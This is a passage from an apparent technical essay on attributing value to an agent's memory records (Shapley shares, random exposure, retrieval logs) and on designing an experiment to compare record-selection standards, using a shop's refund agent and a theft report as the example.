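$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K - |S| - 1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the records in S arrive before record i. The shares always add up to the difference between admitting all the records and admitting none. The equal split is a rule for dividing credit, not a prediction of what each record would gain alone. The payment list's share is 2.0, but admitting it alone would gain nothing.

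Calculating the shares exactly requires running the agent on every subset of the records, and twenty records have more than a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Yang and colleagues sample random orders instead. If results are on a scale from 0 to 1, their error bound implies that about 1,340 orders would put all twenty shares within 0.1 of their exact values with 95% probability. This would take nearly 27,000 runs for one refund and cost about $450 in input tokens if each record has 200 tokens.

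Fewer orders may be enough to spot serious harm. Yang and colleagues' method found 85.9% of the harmful records planted in long test dialogues. Suppressing the records it identified restored the right result in 82.3% of cases, 25.5 percentage points more than with single removals. The shares can only be as good as the results they divide. *MemLens* (2026), for example, computes them from a language model's score of the answer, so any bias in that model also biases the shares.

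### Showing records at random

Removal tests and Shapley shares apply to records the agent has in its context. If a retriever never returns a record, deleting that record from the store changes nothing, so its measured value is zero even if it would have been useful. *Causal Memory Policy* found that 54% of the records needed to answer questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations, had zero measured value for this reason, as did 67% in another benchmark, LoCoMo.

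The researchers solved this by choosing part of the context at random. In the main experiment, the retriever filled four of six places, and the other two went to records drawn from a pool of about 32. Over 90 runs, the schedule put each record in the pool in five or six randomly chosen runs. A record's estimated value is the average score of the runs that included it minus the average score of the other runs. Because those runs were chosen at random, the difference can't come from a retriever's tendency to return certain records for easier questions.

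One question was which streaming service a user had started most recently, and the answer was Disney+. A remark about a free trial was needed to answer it but ranked 23rd of 458 by similarity. Deleting the remark from the store never changed the context, so deletion estimated its value as exactly 0. Random exposure put the remark in the context six times and gave an estimate of +0.70, with a standard error of 0.33. Across the benchmark, random exposure ranked a randomly chosen needed record above a randomly chosen unneeded one 66% of the time, compared with 54% for deletion.

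A record needed for the answer can also have a negative value. Another question asked for the total time a user had spent gaming, which was 140 hours. That total included ten hours on one game, but the record of those ten hours had an estimated value of −0.26, because a model given one part without the others tends to report that part as the total.

Random records take up places that better ones could have filled. The average F1 score of the answers fell by 0.026, which is small enough to be chance. The largest losses were on questions the retriever already handled well. The reported experiments cost $193 in total for about 80,000 calls to the model.

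Scaling up is harder, because with two random places per run, the shop would need 125,000 runs to show each of its 50,000 records five times. A smaller pool helps only if it contains the needed records. The researchers used the answer key to help build theirs, and the three practical selection rules they tried found almost none of the needed records.

The choice of candidates can reverse a result. Picking the newest records did almost as well as perfect selection when there were ten or fewer candidates, but it found none of the needed records in full stores, even when eight could be picked.

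A shop shouldn't run such an experiment on live payments, because the agent could receive email E by chance. The shop could instead replay old refunds with a payment tool that moves no money.

*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that a shop's ordinary logs can't replace experiments if the system always retrieves the same number of records. Suppose the system retrieves three records for every refund and 80% of refunds go well. Perhaps 50% would go well with no records and each record adds 10 points, or perhaps 20% would go well and each adds 20. Both accounts fit the logs, and data from more refunds wouldn't distinguish them. In this simple case the logs can still show that one record is better than another, which is enough to rank them, but they can't show whether including a record is better than leaving its place empty.

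Behnam's remedy is to share one store between questions, vary how many records the system retrieves, and include some relevant records that it has rarely retrieved. On one collection of questions, these changes made it possible to determine the value of 79.7% of records from the logs, up from 0.1%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on that collection and rose by 2.7 on another benchmark.

### What no experiment can settle

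Experiments can test the factual claims people make for a standard. They can show whether a topical filter loses useful records, whether a model can recognise a decisive record before acting, and whether a reader can disregard an obsolete policy. They can also show that one standard leads to better results than another by a given measure, but not that the measure is the right one.

In one case, the earlier theft check costs 1 unit and the shop bears only a tenth of the harm from a refund to a stolen card. The table gives the average payoff per refund.

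| Losses counted | Pay without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| Only the shop's | 9.4 | 8.8 |

For the same refunds, which policy comes out best depends on the row used. A larger sample would make the figures more precise but would not settle which row to use, because that depends on what the shop owes to the cardholder and the bank.

Admissibility raises the same difficulty. Experimenters can count how often an agent uses another customer's note, and in a long experiment they might measure whether customers become less willing to share information. But the results can't determine how much a faster refund must be worth to justify using the note. Experimenters should therefore choose their measure before they see any results, and report payoffs and violations separately so that readers can weigh them according to their own priorities.

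### A design that separates the standards

An experiment to find out which standard an agent should follow would have to vary similarity, decision value and admissibility independently. Existing tests tend to vary only one or two of these. In InMind, the facts the agent needs all have low similarity to the request, while the experiments on distracting passages use text with high similarity and no decision value. The refund example shows how small changes to a single case could vary all three factors independently.

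To vary similarity, the experimenter writes two versions of the theft report. The close version is headed "Refund warning" and is about refunds to the card ending 0932. In the distant version, somebody took a customer's wallet on a bus, and the card ending 0932 was in it.

A test of decision value keeps the report the same and changes the payment record. If the card ending 0932 paid for order 4417, the report is a reason to stop the refund. If another card paid, the report makes no difference to the refund. Admissibility depends on a label outside the report's text, which either permits the shop to use the report for payment checks or limits its use to a police inquiry.

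These choices produce eight versions of the refund. The last three columns show whether a perfect selector for each standard would admit the report, assuming that other refund records rank high enough in similarity to exclude the distant version.

| Wording | Did this card pay? | Use permitted? | Similarity | Decision value | Decision value and admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Yes | Yes | Admit | Admit | Admit |
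| Close | Yes | No | Admit | Admit | Leave out |
| Close | No | Yes | Admit | Leave out | Leave out |
| Close | No | No | Admit | Leave out | Leave out |
| Distant | Yes | Yes | Leave out | Admit | Admit |
| Distant | Yes | No | Leave out | Admit | Leave out |
| Distant | No | Yes | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Distant | No | No | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

The experimenter would need several hundred cases like this from different kinds of work, such as travel, medicine and software, each in a store of realistic size. People who know the work should decide the right action in advance. A program can then score the agent without a judge by checking what its tools did, for instance whether the payment went out. The models used to check that a wording is close or distant should be different from the retrievers being tested. InMind took this precaution for only one of its two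 embeddings.

Every selector should fill the same number of places for the same reader, and comparisons of violations should be made at equal recall. The main measure of a selector is how much more often it admits the report when the report matters, with wording and permission held fixed:

$$\Delta_V = P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{this card paid}) - P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{another card paid})$$

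This difference will be close to zero for a ranking by similarity to the request, because neither the request nor the report has changed. The experiment would show how far above zero the difference is for the alternatives, and how much of the improvement carries over to the payments.

Two further conditions would help to explain the results. In one, the agent would be given the report at random, regardless of what a selector would have chosen. In the other, the agent would have both the report and the payment record in its context. If it still pays the thief, the fault lies in how the agent read its context, as in InMind's controls.

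In the other condition, a perfect selector for each standard picks the records from the answer key. If the perfect selector for decision value prevents many bad refunds and a practical one doesn't, the standard is sound by this measure and the practical selector is too weak. If even the perfect selector prevents hardly any, ranking by decision value is of little use to that reader.

A test would need roughly 400 cases per selector in each row to detect a difference of ten percentage points when about half of the actions are right, or fewer if all the selectors get the same cases. With five selectors and eight rows, that makes 16,000 runs, which would cost about $500 at 4,000 input tokens each.

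A fourth factor, such as whether the warning is split between two records, would double the number of rows. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage investment portfolios, tested four memory factors using only half of their sixteen possible combinations. This saves money, but each factor's own effect can't be separated from the joint effect of the other three. Since the standards disagree about how the factors combine, the experiment proposed here should include all sixteen combinations.

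A shop won't see the rows equally often, as the experiment does. The fifth row, where a permitted and decisive report is worded unlike the request, might describe one refund in fifty or one in a million. A separate search for theft reports costs about 3 cents by the earlier estimate and prevents a $200 loss if it finds a report, so it pays for itself if the fifth row comes up more than about once in 6,700 refunds. The shop can estimate that rate without a language model by matching the card numbers of its past refunds against the theft reports it held at the time.
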